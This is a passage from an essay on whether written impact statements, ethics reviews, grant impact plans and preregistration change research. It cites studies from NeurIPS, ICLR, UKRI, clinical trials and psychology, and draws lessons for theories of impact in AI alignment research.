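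*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examines a random sample of 300 statements. Some authors omitted harms or denied that there were any. Others described the benefits at length and ended with a brief caveat, for example that any reinforcement learning method might have military uses.

About 64% of the statements identified who might be affected, although sometimes only by naming a field such as healthcare. Only about 10% mentioned when the effects might occur, and these rarely went beyond distinguishing immediate from long-term effects. Efficiency was the most common theme, appearing in 30% of statements, and some authors treated it as a benefit without explaining who would gain.

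Few of these statements would do well on the tests applied to alignment researchers' premises. If an author writes that a method could one day help doctors or be misused by criminals, no later event can show the author was wrong.

### What the authors made of it

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, 74% of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. The vast majority spent less than two hours on the impact statement, far less than MATS expected fellows to spend on a research plan. About 84% wrote it with their co-authors and no outside help.

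More than 75% of those who had submitted a paper believed the statements did not affect whether their paper was accepted. Almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge the statements. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued having to think about the impact of their work.

Abuhamad and Rheault recruited their small sample through mailing lists and social media, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Their survey did not report how many authors changed their research because of the statement, and the two studies of the statements' text could not measure this either. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought it was too early to know whether writing the statements had changed anyone's later work, and suggested interviewing researchers to find out.

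They did find signs that the statements came too late to affect the papers themselves. Authors described the impact of their work in retrospect, which suggests that most wrote the statement near the end of a project. This was partly because the organisers announced the rule when much of the research was already well advanced. So most of these statements were probably post hoc, like Nanda's reasons for interpretability.

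### From a statement to a checklist

For 2021 the conference's new chairs replaced the compulsory section with a checklist, explaining that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in discussing it. On the checklist, authors indicated whether they had discussed any potential negative societal impacts. Ashurst and colleagues pointed out that this discussion now had to fit within the page limit with the rest of the paper, whereas the 2020 statements had not counted towards it.

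The 2024 version, reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), asks about positive and negative impacts. Authors may answer no if they explain why. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, answers no and explains that it briefly mentions a benefit and does not address any negative impacts. This describes the omission without giving a reason for it. One paper can't show how common such answers are, but it does show that authors can answer the question with little effort.

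*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) reviews a smaller field where such statements are often optional. It finds that researchers underuse them and often do not engage with the ethics of their own work. It also criticises the NeurIPS checklist for encouraging researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy, and proposes that conferences collect statements a week before the paper is due. The earlier deadline might produce more thoughtful statements, but by then it is far too late for researchers to choose a different project.

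NeurIPS had a stronger measure in 2020, a separate ethics review. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers could flag a paper, and that flagged papers with good technical reviews went to ethics advisers. Of the 13 papers that reached the advisers, the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data. These decisions affected only 11 of the more than 9,000 submissions, and revising an impact section does not change the research.

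### When a reviewer objects

Ethics reviews offer a way to test whether outside pressure changes research or only its description. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied ICLR, another leading AI conference, which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. They found 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds, searched for later versions, and confirmed 446 by hand.

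| Change after the ethics flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly a change of wording | 153 | 34% |
| Change to methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Authors in the last group had taken steps such as removing identifying details from their data, adding safety evaluations or obtaining consent. Nishi and colleagues read 25 cases more closely and saw authors make concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then leave those concessions out of the next version. One of the three authors they interviewed called peer review "really about an editorial process".

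The true effect of a flag could be larger or smaller than 17%. It could be larger because the 446 papers are only 24% of the flagged papers that failed, and some authors may have abandoned the other projects because of the criticism. It could be smaller because some of the 76 may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons, and the study had no comparison group of unflagged papers. Some flags may also have been mistaken. Still, the study gives little reason to expect much from a short statement that authors write themselves, since authors usually kept their methods even after a reviewer raised a specific objection.

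Asking researchers about impact earlier may work better. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) describes a review at Stanford University that researchers must complete before receiving certain grants. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who set it up, reported in 2021 that it had covered 41 proposals in its first year and that 58% of the researchers they surveyed felt it had influenced the design of their project. The 58% figure is self-reported, and people may be generous to a panel that controls their funding. However, these researchers had to answer to a panel and had not yet done the work, so they could still change it easily.

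### Pathways to Impact

British grant applicants also had to describe the expected impact of their research before doing it. The Research Councils introduced Pathways to Impact in 2009, according to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*. Applicants wrote a two-page plan for reaching people outside universities who might use the research, and a summary of up to 4,000 characters on who would benefit and how.

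UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which now oversees the councils, removed both documents from 1 March 2020. In *Pathways to Impact*, UKRI said it wanted to reduce bureaucracy and let applicants address impact throughout the application, where it had become a core consideration. The University of Westminster's *What we know about changes to Impact in UKRI proposals* gives a blunter reason, reporting that UKRI had found the documents of little benefit in funding decisions.

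If so, a decade of compulsory theories of impact had done little to help the funder tell good applications from bad ones. UKRI's stated reasons concern paperwork and selection, so, as with the grades at MATS, they don't settle whether writing the plans helped applicants design better projects. The decision was contentious, and two years later UKRI was consulting on the role of impact in applications, as Research Professional News reported in *Consultation follows controversial move to scrap Pathways to Impact requirement*.

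One likely reason the documents had limited value is that applicants exaggerated. If most applicants promise more than they believe, a reader learns little from any one applicant's claims. For *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact*, Chubb and Watermeyer interviewed academics in Britain and Australia about the impact statements in their funding proposals. Interviewees described embellishing their claims as a normal part of competing for money, which Chubb and Watermeyer called "impact sensationalism" in the title of a 2016 blog post. Interviews can't establish how many applicants exaggerated or by how much.

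NeurIPS authors thought the impact statement would not affect their chances of acceptance, and many spent an hour or two on it. Grant applicants thought theirs might affect their chances of funding, so they had reason to exaggerate their expected impact. Neither group gained anything by writing down the weakest premise in its plan.

Toomey and colleagues report that some other funders still require impact plans, including the Dutch Research Council and Horizon Europe, in its grants to individual researchers. They also describe a study by Phippen and Rutt (2024), who interviewed 40 British academics with highly rated records of impact. None had done the research first and only then looked for people who might use it. This counts against plans that bring in users only at the end, as many theories of impact for alignment do with AI companies. Planning may still be useful, because an academic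 who involves users from the start may be following a better plan.

### Registering a hypothesis before seeing the data

Medicine and psychology provide much stronger evidence that the timing of a written statement matters. In preregistration, researchers record what they will test and how before they see the results.

This matters because researchers usually measure many things. Suppose a drug does nothing, and each measurement has a 5% chance of a false positive. With ten independent measurements, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the researchers can decide afterwards which measurement was the important one, a useless drug will often seem to work. Requiring them to name it in advance prevents them from switching unnoticed.

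Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published later. The American trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and researchers who use it have to declare their main outcome.

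The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but registration may not explain all of it, because other things also changed between the two periods. Ordinary care for heart disease improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to improve on it, and standards for reporting trials became stricter. The date also only roughly marks the start of compulsory registration, since leading medical journals did not require it until 2005. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations, because the later trials were no less likely to compare a treatment with a placebo and industry sponsorship was unrelated to the results.

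The best evidence that registration mattered is that about half of the later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the main one. If their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, the success rate could have returned to roughly its old level.

### Registered reports in psychology

A registered report goes further than preregistration. Reviewers assess the question and the methods before the researchers collect data, and the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the result.

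Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The two groups of papers also differed in other ways. More than half of the registered reports were replications, which repeat an earlier study, often because researchers doubt it. Replications are rare among ordinary papers. But even among the registered reports on original questions, only about half of the hypotheses were supported. Researchers also choose the format themselves, and may prefer it for risky ideas because a negative result will still get published.

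That guarantee makes it hard to isolate the effect of writing the hypothesis first. Suppose that 44% of all hypotheses in psychology really find support and that nobody ever alters one afterwards. Ordinary journals could still reach 96% if they published every positive result and only a fraction *x* of the negative ones:

0.44 / (0.44 + 0.56*x*) = 0.96, so *x* ≈ 0.03

Publication bias could explain the whole gap only if negative results were about 30 times less likely than positive ones to be published. That is extreme, so researchers probably also adjust their hypotheses or analyses to fit the data. But unpublished negative results could still explain much of the gap, and writing a hypothesis down early doesn't help with those unless somebody also publishes them.

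### What a theory of impact lacks

A registered hypothesis is dated, so researchers cannot claim afterwards to have predicted whatever they found. It is specific enough to be proved wrong, as in the prediction that a drug will reduce heart attacks over five years compared with a placebo. Other people can compare the registered version with the published one. Most theories of impact have none of these features. Researchers can publish one at any stage of the work, it seldom includes a number or a deadline, and no journal or regulator revisits it.

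Some of this is easy to fix, but part of the difference arises because a trial tests its own hypothesis, while whether a theory of impact holds depends on what companies, governments and other researchers do, perhaps many years later. Toomey and colleagues have doubts about predicting impact but accept that researchers can and should preregister their methods.

The two studies from medicine and psychology also did not test whether preregistration leads researchers to ask better questions. Preregistration makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results. At most, the evidence suggests that dated theories of impact would make it harder for researchers to replace a failed reason for their work with a new one unnoticed.

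Researchers could still register the early links of a theory of impact, since they can test those themselves. For example, outsiders mostly have to rely on the Google DeepMind interpretability team's own account of what it had expected of sparse autoencoders. If the team had published a dated record of its prediction, the test and what it would do if the prediction failed, outsiders could check that account.

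Funders could also borrow from registered reports, in which a journal commits to publishing a study before its results are known. A researcher who admits that a key assumption has failed may lose the grant, much as a psychologist with a negative result may lose the publication. A funder could agree in advance to keep paying researchers who drop a project for that reason, so that they can start a better one. Applicants would then have less to lose by naming the assumption most likely to fail.
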